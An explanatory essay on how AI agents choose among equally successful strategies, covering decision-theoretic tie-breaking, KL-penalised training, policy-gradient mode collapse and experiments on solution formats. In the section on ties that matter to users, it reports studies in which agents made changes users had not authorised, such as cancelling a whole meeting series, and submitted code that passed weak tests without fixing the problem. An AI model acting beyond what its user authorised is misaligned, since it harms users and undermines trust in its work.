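# Which of Several Equally Successful Strategies an AI Agent Picks, and How to Steer the Choice

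## What is a tie between strategies, and why does something have to break it?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that does tasks by acting on a computer. It runs commands, clicks buttons, edits files and calls other software. Most tasks can be done in several ways. When those ways succeed equally well, success can't explain why the agent chose one over another. The explanation must lie elsewhere, for instance in the text the model learned from, how it was trained or the wording of the request. Decision theorists studied what an ideal agent does when two options are equally good long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from their answers.

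Suppose a user asks an agent to rename 200 photos by date. The agent can write a short script that reads the date in each file and renames them all, or it can click through a file manager and rename them one by one. When the agent stops, a program compares the file names with the correct list and returns pass or fail.

The script and the clicking are two *strategies*, or recognisable ways of doing the task. Many different sequences of actions can carry out the same strategy. The checking program is the *task check*, the test or grader that determines whether the agent succeeded. During training, its result can also serve as the *reward*, the number the agent is trained to increase, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The agent's *policy* is its rule for acting, which here gives each strategy a probability, such as 0.7 for the script and 0.3 for clicking. Strategies that get the same score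 on the task check are in a *tie*. The *tie-break* is whatever determines which of them the agent uses, whether or not anyone designed it.

### How many policies are optimal

Pass-or-fail rewards are the natural choice where a program can verify the result. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a paper on training language models with such rewards, writes the basic version as

R(y, y*) = 1 if y is equivalent to y*, and 0 otherwise,

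where y is the model's output and y* a reference answer. A suite of software tests can take the place of the reference answer. Either way, the formula has no term for how the output came about.

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, gives the general definition of what such a reward leaves open. Let Q*(s, a) be the highest total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The optimal actions in s are those that reach the maximum:

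A*(s) = argmax over a of Q*(s, a).

A policy is optimal if, in every situation, it puts all its probability on actions in A*(s), however it divides the probability among them. If the script and the clicking both pass with certainty, then "script with probability p, otherwise click" is optimal for every p from 0 to 1. There are even more optimal policies at the level of single actions. If no new name clashes with an old one along the way, an agent that clicks can rename the 200 photos in any of 200! orders, a number with 375 digits. Xu argues that reasoning tasks commonly have more than one optimal policy, because many of them have several valid solution paths.

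Whether the two strategies tie depends on whether the designer discounts later rewards. Reinforcement learning designers often do this by multiplying a reward by a factor γ below 1 for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a pass after 3 steps is worth about 0.97 and a pass after 400 clicks about 0.02, so the script scores higher. Without discounting, both are worth 1, so they tie.

Builders of agent tests often want a large optimal set because they do not want to fail an agent for solving a task in an unforeseen way. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) points out that a check on the final state of the computer allows different paths to the same goal. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues built the 440 desktop tasks in *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) on this principle. One task is to rename three tracks in an audio editor. One group of agents could only click and type on the screen, and the other could only issue commands,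 but both got the same instruction, starting state and final check. A designer can also shrink the set without prescribing a route. The evaluator in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which covers 507 business tasks, does not require a particular sequence of actions but rejects runs that leave duplicate records or alter unrelated ones. A photo check designed the same way would fail an agent that also renamed the videos in the next folder.

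None of this determines which strategy in the set the agent uses. The agent still has to rename the photos somehow, and even if it chooses at random, it picks a given strategy with some probability p. Something other than the reward must determine p.

### Ties that matter to the user and ties that do not

Some strategies pass the check and suit the user equally well, so any way of choosing between them will do. For example, few people care whether the agent renames the January photos before the February ones, or which command a throwaway script uses to loop over the files.

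Other strategies tie for the check but not for the user, because they differ in something the check leaves out. Side effects are the clearest case. For example, an agent might cancel the one meeting the user named and also cancel the whole recurring series. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. The test recorded separately whether the agent met the goal and whether it changed anything the user had not authorised. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% also made an unauthorised change. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because it includes 45 deliberately ambiguous requests that had an empty goal condition and on which any change counted as a violation. On the other 156 tasks the share was 4.1%. Still, models with nearly the same success rate differed a good deal. DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4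 in 88.1%, but 19.9% of all DeepSeek's runs both met the goal and made an unauthorised change, against 6.5% for GPT-5.4.

A pass-or-fail check also doesn't measure how many steps or tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) a strategy uses. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Universe*, had six models attempt 244 desktop tasks twice, once by clicking only and once with commands available as well. On the tasks that a model solved both times, which are ties under the check, clicking alone took between 1.10 and 2.63 times as many steps, depending on the model. Most models also used fewer tokens when they had commands, though one used slightly more.

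But a user might want more than speed from the photo agent. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) argues, on conceptual grounds and without measurements, that command-line actions are far more consequential than clicks and harder to reverse. In the photo example, a script with a wrong date format would mislabel 200 files before anyone could react, while a clicking agent would get the first few wrong where the user could see it.

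Tied strategies can also differ in how much work they leave for the people who review and maintain the result. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 code changes written by AI agents, focusing on changes that had passed the automated tests of a well-known benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing changes, even after METR adjusted for their accepting only 68% of comparable human changes that the projects had actually merged. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Some of the rejected changes were not ties in the sense used here, because they passed only weak tests and didn't fix the problem. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and those did tie with a cleaner solution on everything the tests measured.

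Finally, many apparent ties are only *near-ties*, in which the scores differ slightly. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) defines a policy as ε-optimal if, after every possible history, its expected reward is less than ε below the best attainable. Clicking and using commands often produce similar scores but seldom identical ones. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a clicking agent passed 75.2% of a shared set of tasks at 288 seconds per task, and a command-line agent passed 67.2% at 141 seconds per task. The two agents ran on different models, so the eight-point difference combines the effect of the model with the effect of clicking versus using commands.

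The kind of task can also turn a near-tie into a clear win. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the best clicking agent passed 59.1% of tasks and the best command-line agent 48.2%. The command-line figure rose to 69.3% when the researchers repaired gaps in the available commands, using information from the checks themselves. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) describes 45 phone tasks chosen to suit commands, such as bulk edits and filtering, on which every command-line agent beat every clicking agent in about half the steps. In a bulk edit such as renaming 200 photos, if each rename by clicking has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all 200 are right is only about 82%. Two finished runs can therefore tie exactly, because both folders pass, even though their strategies had different chances of success.

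### Arbitrary choice, fixed order and second criteria

Decision theory offers several ways to handle an exact tie, the simplest of which is to accept any choice. Leike writes that when several actions attain the optimal value, how the agent breaks the tie "is irrelevant and can be arbitrary", and it may just as well randomise.

How a tie is broken doesn't affect the reward, but it can decide all of the agent's behaviour, as an example in the same thesis shows. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, starts with beliefs about every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike constructs starting beliefs under which AIXI expects a string of bits to flip some of its actions before they reach the environment. All strings are equally likely, so every sequence of actions has the same expected result when averaged over them. If AIXI also counts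 rewards over only a limited number of steps, every policy is optimal, and what it does depends only on how its designer breaks ties. A pass-or-fail check does rule out some strategies, such as those that name photos wrongly, but the choice among the strategies that pass still depends only on how ties are broken.

A fixed order can break ties. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents whose reward depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them. Its proofs need a definite policy, so it numbers every possible probability distribution over outcomes, and every policy. Among the policies with maximal reward, the agent takes the one whose outcome distribution has the lowest number. If several policies lead to that distribution, it takes the lowest-numbered policy. If "outcome" covers only the file names, the script and the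 clicking have the same outcome, and the numbering of policies decides between them. If "outcome" also covers a leftover script file in the folder, the numbering of outcome distributions decides first. The agent makes the same choice every time, which is useful for proofs and prediction. But the numbering is arbitrary. It isn't based on anyone's preference, and a different numbering would give a different agent with the same reward.

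A third treatment looks for a further respect in which one of the tied policies is better. The standard example comes from tasks that never end, where a policy's *gain* is its average reward per step in the long run:

gain = limit, as T grows, of (1/T) × expected sum of r₁ + … + r_T.

Two policies can have the same gain but earn different rewards at the start. If one earns 5 on the first day, another earns 0, and both earn 1 a day after that, both have a gain of 1. *Bias* captures the difference by adding up how far each day's reward is above or below the gain. The first policy has a bias of 4 and the second a bias of −1, so a bias-optimal agent prefers the first. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) describes the rest of this hierarchy, where each level breaks ties left by the levels below it. The highest level is Blackwell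 optimality, which requires a policy to be best for every discount factor from some threshold up to, but not including, 1.

In the photo example, the reward arrives once, at the end, so both strategies have a long-run average reward of 0 and a bias of 1. The next level accounts for when the reward arrives, so it ranks the 3-step strategy above the 400-step one. Two scripts of equal length would still tie at every level. All the levels use only the same stream of rewards, so the hierarchy can account for delay but not for whether the user finds a log of the changes easier to review. A criterion like that has to be added from outside the hierarchy, for example as a tie-breaking bonus, which is a small extra reward for one of the passing strategies.

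### Why data cannot confirm an exact tie

All these rules assume that someone knows there is a tie, but *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) shows that data can do little to establish one. In its opening example, one policy earns 2 per step in the long run and another earns 2 + θ, where θ is an unknown number close to zero and every observed reward contains random noise. The second policy is better if θ is positive, and the first is better if θ is negative. If θ is exactly zero, the gains tie and the first policy wins on bias. No statistical test can establish that θ is zero, because any finite set of observations that fits zero also fits some tiny positive and negative values.

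Their main theorem generalises the example. A learning algorithm can stop after finite time and certify its answer, at any chosen confidence level, if and only if the problem has a single *Bellman optimal* policy. Roughly, a policy is Bellman optimal if no change of action in any situation would improve its gain, or improve its bias while leaving the gain the same. With two or more such policies, the algorithm may well have the right answer but can never certify it.

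Boone and Tuynman give an algorithm that treats policies as tied when their estimated values lie within a tolerance of each other, and then compares the tied policies on the next criterion. After t steps the tolerance is t^(−1/4). Sampling error typically shrinks faster, at about t^(−1/2), so the estimates for truly tied policies end up within the tolerance. Because the tolerance itself shrinks toward zero, any real gap ends up larger than it. The chance of a wrong recommendation therefore goes to zero as t grows.

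It takes many runs to establish that two agent strategies are equally successful. If each passes about 90% of the time, 1,000 independent runs of each give a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points on the difference. Narrowing the margin to 1 point takes roughly 6,900 runs of each, and 0.1 points takes about 690,000. "Equally successful" in an experiment therefore means equal to within some margin, and differences smaller than that margin can still matter. Xu shows that when a reward gives several actions nearly the same value, a minute change in the reward can abruptly switch the optimal policy from one to another. If an agent almost always writes scripts, pass rates alone can't show whether the cause is a tie-break or a real advantage too small to detect.

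One way around the problem is to read the check's code. If it only compares file names, any two runs that leave the same names in the folder tie exactly, and no statistics are needed. How often each strategy leaves the right names is still uncertain.

### Measuring how far a choice leans

To say how strongly an agent favours one of several tied strategies, one needs a distance between probability distributions. The *total variation distance* between P and Q is the share of probability that one would have to move to turn P into Q:

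TV(P, Q) = ½ × sum over x of |P(x) − Q(x)|.

Total variation distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with nothing in common. Suppose an agent can choose among five tools that would all do the job, and its shares of use are 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. An agent with no preference would have a share of 0.2 for each tool. The differences are 0.4 for the favourite and 0.1 for each of the other four, which add up to 0.8. The distance is half of that, 0.4, which is the share that would have to move from the favourite to the other tools to make all five equal.

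The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) also measures how far one distribution has moved from another, but by ratios:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over x of P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x)).

For the five tools, the KL divergence is 0.6 × ln 3 + 0.4 × ln ½, or about 0.38. Swapping the two distributions, so that it is measured from the uniform shares to the agent's, changes it to about 0.33. KL divergence has no upper limit, and it is infinite if P gives some probability to an option to which Q gives zero probability. The total variation distance can never exceed the square root of half the KL divergence, which is about 0.44 here.

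Total variation distance also shows how little reward constrains a choice between tied strategies. Leike proves that, when rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the values of two policies differ by at most the total variation distance between the histories they produce. Policies that behave alike must therefore receive similar rewards, but equal rewards don't imply similar behavior. For example, an agent that always scripts and an agent that always clicks are at the maximum distance of 1 from each other, yet they receive the same reward if both always pass.

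Both measures depend on what counts as a strategy. If we count the four less popular tools as one strategy, "something else", the same agent has shares of 0.6 and 0.4, only 0.1 from an even split. The measures also depend on what we compare the shares with. Uniform shares describe an agent with no preference, which may not be what a user expects, whether "expects" means has in mind, predicts or would approve of. If a user expects the favourite every time, the right comparison is a share of 1 for that tool, and the agent is also 0.4 from that.

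## Which strategy does a pass-or-fail reward favour in theory?

Training on a pass-or-fail reward can shift probability between passing strategies even though the reward scores them equally. Theorists have published two accounts of what happens, each with a proof that rests on different assumptions about how training works. In one, passing strategies keep the proportions they had before training. In the other, the most likely passing strategy gains on the rest until it has almost all the probability.

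The photo agent is an example for both. Suppose that before training it writes a correct script (A) with probability 0.5, clicks through the file manager (B) with probability 0.3, and renames the photos by download date instead of the date taken (C) with probability 0.2. These starting probabilities are its *prior*. A and B always pass and C always fails, so A and B tie exactly and the agent succeeds 80% of the time. A is 5/3 times as likely as B.

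### The reward alone leaves the split open

A and B tie exactly, so every split between them is optimal as long as the agent avoids C. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes the objective as "completely flat" over the passing distributions.

Some papers make a stronger claim. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) state that without an explicit bonus for randomness, any optimal policy puts all its probability on a single output. But in their appendix, they find that every distribution over passing outputs reaches the same maximum. Policies that always produce the same passing output are therefore optimal, but the objective doesn't favour them over policies that spread probability across several passing outputs. If training does produce a single-output policy, the cause must be the training method.

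### With a KL penalty, tied strategies keep their old ratio

Developers often add a *KL penalty*, a training term that charges the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one it started from. Training then tries to maximise

expected reward under q − β × KL(q‖p),

where p is the starting distribution, q is the distribution after training and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best q, multiply each starting probability by exp(reward/β) and divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1:

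q*(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting this into the objective gives β × ln Z − β × KL(q‖q*). The first term does not depend on q. The KL divergence is zero when q equals q* and positive otherwise, so q* is the only optimum.

For two strategies, Z cancels:

q*(A) / q*(B) = p(A) / p(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β).

If A and B earn the same reward, the last factor is 1 and the old ratio does not change. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) make the same point about individual outputs in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. If one correct output was k times as likely as another before training, it is still k times as likely at the optimum.

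In the photo example, β = 1 gives A a probability of 0.572, B 0.343 and C 0.084. With β = 0.2, the probabilities are 0.624, 0.374 and 0.002. Lowering β makes C less likely but keeps A 5/3 times as likely as B. As β approaches zero, the optimal distribution approaches 0.625 for A and 0.375 for B, which is the starting distribution with the failures removed and the rest scaled up. Dymetman calls this limit the *filtered model*. At β = 0 itself, however, there is no penalty, and every mix of A and B scores equally again.

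The value of β therefore controls how often the agent succeeds, but not how it divides its successes. Dymetman gives a formula for the β that produces a chosen success rate μ from a starting rate s:

1/β = ln(μ/(1 − μ)) − ln(s/(1 − s)).

An agent that starts with an 80% success rate needs a β of about 0.31 to reach 99% and about 0.18 to reach 99.9%. An agent that starts at 10% needs about 0.15 to reach 99%. The same β can therefore lead to very different success rates in different models.

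### Policy gradient as a search for the nearest passing policy

Many developers train without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that the result is much the same, because *policy gradient* methods stay close to the starting model anyway. These methods sample the model's own outputs and raise the probability of those that scored well.

Their Lemma 5.1 concerns *rejection sampling*, which means drawing outputs from a distribution p and discarding every failure. The lemma states that the distribution of the survivors solves

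minimise KL(q‖p), subject to E_q[R] = 1,

where R is the pass-or-fail reward and E_q[R] is its average under q. The proof is short. Any q that always passes has all its probability on passing outputs, and for such a q, KL(q‖p) equals its divergence from the survivors' distribution plus a constant, −ln(probability of passing under p). The minimum is therefore the survivors' distribution itself.

For the photo agent, the remaining strategies are scripting (A), with probability 0.625, and clicking (B), with probability 0.375. This distribution has a KL divergence of 0.22 from the starting policy. The divergence is 0.26 for an even split between A and B, 0.69 for always scripting and 1.20 for always clicking.

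Theorem 5.2 extends this from sampling to training. Let π₀ be the starting policy, Π the set of policies the model can represent and P* the set of distributions that always pass. Under "suitable regularity conditions", policy gradient converges to

π† = argmin over π in P* ∩ Π of KL(π‖π₀),

the passing policy closest to the start.

The proof treats training as a repeated two-step procedure. The first step filters the current policy by discarding its failures, as in the lemma. The second fits the model to the filtered distribution by choosing the π in Π that minimises the KL divergence from that distribution to π. A policy-gradient step is one step of gradient descent on this fitting problem. If the fit is exact, the photo agent's probabilities reach 0.625, 0.375 and 0 after one round and stay there. A developer could approximate this procedure by collecting successful runs, training on them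 until the fit is good, and only then collecting new ones.

The version of the theorem in the paper's appendix has stricter conditions. It covers exponential families, roughly models whose log-probabilities are linear in their parameters before normalisation. The family must have *full support*, meaning that every policy in it gives every output some probability, and must contain a policy that always passes. Taken literally, these requirements conflict if any output fails, so the theorem makes sense only as a statement about a limit. Shenfeld and colleagues add that neural networks do not generally form such a family, which may prevent exact convergence.

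The appendix also allows inexact fits as long as their errors have a finite sum, but this condition is too weak. Suppose the first fit gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0 instead of 0.625, 0.375 and 0, an error of about 0.013. The agent now always passes, so filtering changes nothing and every later fit can be exact. The total error is about 0.013, but the agent stays at 0.7 and 0.3 because filtering preserves the existing ratio, even one changed by an earlier error.

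### Why the likelier strategy can gain

Ordinary training takes a small step toward the filtered distribution and then samples again, so each fit is far from exact. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) track how the probabilities change during such training and reach the opposite conclusion from Shenfeld and colleagues.

They give each outcome i a *logit* zᵢ, a number that training adjusts directly. The *softmax* function turns logits into probabilities:

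pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / sum over k of exp(zₖ).

Gradient ascent changes each logit in proportion to its effect on expected reward. That effect is pᵢ × aᵢ, where the *advantage* aᵢ is the reward of outcome i minus the current average reward. Because ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) is just zᵢ − zⱼ, their equation follows directly:

d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

The left side is the rate at which the log of the ratio between i and j changes over training time t. On the right, each advantage is multiplied by the probability of its outcome, because the model learns from its own samples and an outcome it produces more often contributes to more of the updates.

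When A and B both pass, they have the same advantage, which is 1 minus the success rate, or simply the failure rate. The equation becomes

d/dt ln(p(A)/p(B)) = failure rate × (p(A) − p(B)).

At the start this is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The ratio moves in A's favour even though the rewards are equal.

A sampled batch shows the same effect. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a common algorithm for training on pass-or-fail rewards, samples several attempts at a task. It calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If a group of eight contains four passing scripts, two passing clicking runs and two failures, each pass gets an advantage of 0.58 and each failure gets −1.73. There are twice as many passing scripts as passing clicking runs, so A's logit rises twice as much as B's.

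How far this goes can be worked out without a simulation. A's logit grows at a speed of failure rate × p(A), and B's at failure rate × p(B). Multiplying the first speed by exp(−z(A)) and the second by exp(−z(B)) gives the same number, because each probability is exp(z) over the same total. The difference

exp(−z(A)) − exp(−z(B))

therefore never changes. If the starting logits are the logarithms of the starting probabilities, it equals 1/0.5 − 1/0.3, or about −1.33. The sum of the three logits is also constant, since their changes cancel. With these two constants, the success rate determines all three probabilities.

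| Success rate | A and B, optimum with a KL penalty | A and B, plain softmax gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (start) | 0.500 and 0.300 | 0.500 and 0.300 |
| 99% | 0.619 and 0.371 | 0.782 and 0.208 |
| 99.9% | 0.624 and 0.375 | 0.904 and 0.095 |
| 99.99% | 0.625 and 0.375 | 0.965 and 0.035 |

In the limit, A's logit grows without bound while B's levels off, so A's probability tends to 1. If A and B had started exactly equal, they would have stayed equal, but Sinha and colleagues point out that any small difference breaks this balance.

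In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive the same pattern for GRPO. They treat each recurring way of solving a problem as one option and study the average update, ignoring sampling noise. A passing option grows if its share of the passing probability exceeds the sum of the squares of all such shares. For A and B the threshold is 0.625² + 0.375², or about 0.53, so A grows and B shrinks. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes the speed of training but not its path, so the last column of the table also applies to their model of GRPO.

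In that model, Rad and colleagues also find that mistakes by the check slow learning but do not change where it ends, as long as the check passes good runs more often than bad ones. The result assumes that the check makes mistakes equally often on every good option. If it wrongly failed clicking runs more often than scripts, A and B would no longer be tied in expected reward.

### How the two accounts fit together

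Both accounts start from the same step. The filtered distribution minus the current one is 0.125 for A, 0.075 for B and −0.2 for C. Multiplying these differences by the success rate of 0.8 gives 0.1, 0.06 and −0.16, which are the speeds of the three logits in the derivation by Sinha and colleagues. Because logits are on a logarithmic scale, A and B would need equal increases to keep the ratio of their probabilities constant. A's larger increase shifts the ratio slightly in its favour, and the next round of sampling starts from there. An exact fit to the filtered distribution would correct the shift before the next round, but a single small step does not.

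A different update rule, *mirror ascent*, removes the effect. Each step multiplies every probability by exp(η × advantage), where η is the step size, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This rule also comes from a KL penalty, but the penalty applies to each step's distance from the current policy, not to the total distance from the starting model. A and B have equal advantages, so their ratio stays the same at every step, and the agent ends at 0.625 and 0.375 without any penalty tied to the starting model. Rad and colleagues note that plain softmax ascent multiplies the advantage by the probability when it updates a logit, while mirror ascent with small steps uses the advantage alone.

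Other rules may favour variety. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (2021) reports that when several policies are optimal, a method that also learns to estimate the value of actions is biased towards those that spread probability widely. This is evidence that collapse is not universal, but the analysis covers simple linear softmax policies in finite environments, so it can't be used to predict how language models will behave.

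Older theory did not settle the question, partly because most of it was meant to prove that the agent reaches the maximum reward. When several actions are optimal, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) tracks only their total probability, not how it is divided among them. *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (2021) proves its convergence rate only for a unique optimal policy. It reports that ties are difficult because optimisation can commit to one optimal action at the expense of another.

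Real training fits neither rule exactly. A language model has no separate logit for "write a script". The same weights produce every strategy on every task, so an update that favours scripts on one task can change the odds of choosing each strategy on another. Common optimisers also rescale the step for each weight. The equations describe a pressure that other effects in a large network can strengthen or weaken.

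Sampling noise also shifts the mix of strategies. Rad and colleagues compare it to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population. The random part of an update shrinks in proportion to 1/√G, where G is the number of attempts in a group. In the textbook model of drift, a type with no advantage takes over the population with a probability equal to its starting share. If A and B drifted this way after C had disappeared, A would take over in 62.5% of training runs and B in 37.5%. The average over many runs would match the filtered model, even though each finished agent would use only one strategy.

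GRPO limits this drift because a group in which every attempt passes has no reward differences to learn from, so it produces no update. At 99% success, only about 8% of groups of eight contain a failure; at 99.9%, under 1% do. Luck matters more early in training. If A and B start almost equally likely, a few unusual groups can put B ahead, and plain softmax ascent then enlarges B's lead.

### Is the divergence exponential, and does a KL penalty leave it unchanged?

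Sinha and colleagues say that the ratio between outcomes diverges exponentially. They argue that once one outcome is ahead, the log of the ratio grows linearly, which would multiply the ratio by a constant factor per unit of time. That would follow if the right side of their equation stayed above some fixed positive number. With a pass-or-fail reward, the right side does not stay above such a number, because the advantage of a passing strategy is the failure rate, and training drives the failure rate towards zero.

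In the photo example, the log-ratio's growth rate slows from 0.04 at the start to about 0.0057 at 99% success and about 0.0008 at 99.9%. Late in training the failure rate falls roughly as 1/(2t), so each tenfold reduction takes about ten times as long as the one before. The ratio of A to B then grows in proportion to √t. In Rad and colleagues' model of GRPO with a perfect check, the failure rate falls as 1/t² and the ratio grows in proportion to t. Both rates are polynomial, which is consistent with the 2020 paper on convergence rates, where a bound on the remaining reward gap shrinks as 1/t when all actions start equally likely.

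Strategy A takes over in the limit, but how often the agent uses it depends on when training stops. If training stops at 99% success, the agent still clicks in about a fifth of its runs.

A second difficulty with the abstract by Sinha and colleagues is that its exponential claim and its claim about ties belong to different update rules. The abstract describes the log-ratio as evolving "linearly in their reward difference", which is true of mirror ascent. Under that rule the log-ratio changes at a constant speed of r(A) − r(B), so unequal rewards produce exponential divergence and equal rewards leave the ratio unchanged. In the theorem's equation, however, the log-ratio drifts even when the rewards are equal, and the speed of change fades.

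Sinha and colleagues also write that their equation holds regardless of KL regularisation, "as long as the objective remains expected return". But a KL penalty to the starting model adds a term to the objective, so that condition fails. The reward for outcome i effectively becomes rᵢ − β × ln(pᵢ/pᵢ(start)), which falls as the outcome's probability rises above its starting value. For the photo agent, the only resting point that leaves every strategy some probability is q*, where the ratio of A to B is back at 5 to 3. Later in the same paper, they make the weaker and more defensible claim that KL regularisation "merely opposes this pressure" and needs careful tuning.

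At the 99% point on the plain-ascent path, the push towards A is 0.0057 and the pull back is about 0.29β, so any β above roughly 0.02 reverses the drift there. With a smaller β, A gets further ahead before the pull exceeds the push, and the return can be very slow because the pull shrinks as B's probability does.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues illustrate the point with a toy problem of 100 actions, in which two separate blocks of 25 earn the reward. GRPO kept using both blocks for every positive β they tried. They therefore distinguish between variety lost through optimisation and variety that the optimal policy itself lacks.

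### Near-ties depend on β and on when training stops

Agents often face near-ties rather than exact ties. Under a KL penalty, a reward difference of Δ between two strategies multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(Δ/β), so the split depends on β, unlike in an exact tie. Suppose scripts score 0.98 on average and clicking scores 1. With β = 0.1, the ratio shifts towards clicking by a factor of only 1.2, and scripts remain more likely. With β = 0.01, the factor is 7.4, and clicking gets about 82% of the probability that the two share. The two are equally likely near β = 0.04. A weak penalty thus turns a difference that few users would notice into a strong preference. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) bases a theorem about strategy collapse on such differences.

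It also matters why the scripts fail. If the agent itself sometimes writes a script with the wrong date format, filtering removes the bad scripts and keeps the good ones. If 10% of A's scripts failed for this reason, the filtered model would choose A and B in the ratio 0.45 to 0.30, or 60% to 40%, and both would always pass. If instead 10% of scripts failed because of random disk errors that no choice of script could prevent, A's expected reward would stay at 0.9, and the probability of clicking would approach 1 as β approached zero.

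Plain gradient ascent can favour the slightly worse strategy for a long time. When scripts score 0.98 and clicking scores 1, the initial push is 0.095 for scripts and 0.063 for clicking, because scripts start out more common. Clicking overtakes only after the average reward gets close to 0.98 and the advantage of scripts has almost gone. The 2020 convergence paper shows a similar delay in a problem with three actions. When the best action started at 5% and a worse one at 1%, training came close to the optimum within 100 iterations. With those two starting values swapped, training first moved towards the worse action and needed more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it. A developer who stopped before then would have an agent that preferred the worse action because it had started out more likely.

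### When the model cannot represent the ideal distribution

So far, the agent could adopt any mixture of A, B and C. Dymetman asks what happens when the model being trained cannot represent the filtered model's distribution. A photo agent that could see only its latest action would have this problem if the correct last step depended on the first. Even a simple check, such as whether a text contains a given word, may produce a filtered distribution that a standard language model cannot match exactly.

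Dymetman's example uses strings of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A string passes if its first and last tokens match, which is true of 9 of the 27 possible strings. The starting model passes about 35% of the time. The trained model generates each token using only the one before it, so it has no access to the first token when it generates the last. Dymetman maximised expected reward minus the KL penalty by gradient ascent for a range of β values.

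At β = 0.2, the trained model put 63% of its probability on 000, 20% on 111 and 14% on 222. The share on 000 rose to 97% at β = 0.1 and 99.6% at β = 0.01. The filtered model would give about 49% to the six passing strings other than 000, 111 and 222. At small β, the total variation distance between the trained and filtered models was about 0.67, although the same restricted family contains a policy about 0.37 from the filtered model.

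Dymetman attributes the collapse to the balance between the two terms. When β is small, even a slight gain in the success rate outweighs a large increase in KL divergence. The easiest way for a restricted model to succeed nearly always is to memorise a few passing outputs. Policies nearer to the filtered model pass less often. The policy that minimises the KL divergence from the filtered model to the policy passes only about 39% of the time.

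The restriction explains only part of this collapse. A model that sees just the previous token can pass every time only if each middle token follows a single first token, which allows at most three passing strings. Perfect success therefore requires dropping six of the nine strings, but not two of the remaining three. A mixture of 000, 111 and 222 in their old proportions passes as often as 000 alone and is closer to the starting model, so it scores higher for every positive β. Gradient ascent settled on a worse policy than this mixture, which the restricted model can also represent.

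Dymetman reports a similar failure in a model that could represent the filtered distribution exactly. For small β, gradient ascent from the starting model still collapsed, because the reward moved the model towards a single output before the penalty could spread the probability out again. Starting from a solution found at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. Two developers with the same starting model, reward and final β can therefore keep different numbers of strategies, depending on whether they lowered β gradually or set it low from the start.

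## Which strategy survives training in experiments?

In most published experiments, training on a right-or-wrong reward leaves a model with one dominant strategy. This is often, but not always, the strategy that scored best before training, and it can be one that the model rarely used. Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics problems, where a program can compare the final answer with a known one. The strategies are ways of writing a solution, such as Python code or ordinary prose. Few of the experiments involve exact ties, because one strategy usually gets more answers right than another.

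### Three solution formats in small models

Outsiders rarely know what a published model saw in pretraining, so they can't tell where its habits came from. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, got around this by pretraining their own language models from scratch, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. Besides general mathematical text, the models saw various mixtures of three collections of solved problems, each with a recognisable format:

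- TinyGSM has 12.3 million problems, each with a solution in the form of a Python function that always has the same name.
- OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million problems, with solutions in Python code between special tags.
- OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million problems, with solutions in prose.

A text search therefore shows which format a model is using. Zhao and colleagues then trained the models on grade-school word problems with a pass-or-fail reward, mostly using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. When a model wrote code, the researchers ran it and took the result as the answer.

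The 150M model previously trained on all three collections switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format within the first epoch (one pass through the training questions). Its accuracy rose fastest over the same period. By the end of training, the switch had slightly reduced the number of questions the model could solve at least once in 64 attempts.

Other mixtures had different winners. In three of the runs, the winner compares with the starting model as follows:

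| Model and solved problems in pretraining | Winning format | Most common at the start? | Most accurate at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150M, TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM | No, 28% against 62% | Yes |
| 150M, TinyGSM and eight passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 | Yes | No |
| 1B, all three collections | Prose | No, the rarest | No |

The two 150M models started with similar shares of each format, but doubling the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 data reversed the result. The model that settled on OpenMathInstruct1 ended with lower accuracy, after a further drop near the end of training. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure mode of reinforcement learning. At 1B, prose also won when the solved problems came only from TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2, even though TinyGSM was again more accurate at the start.

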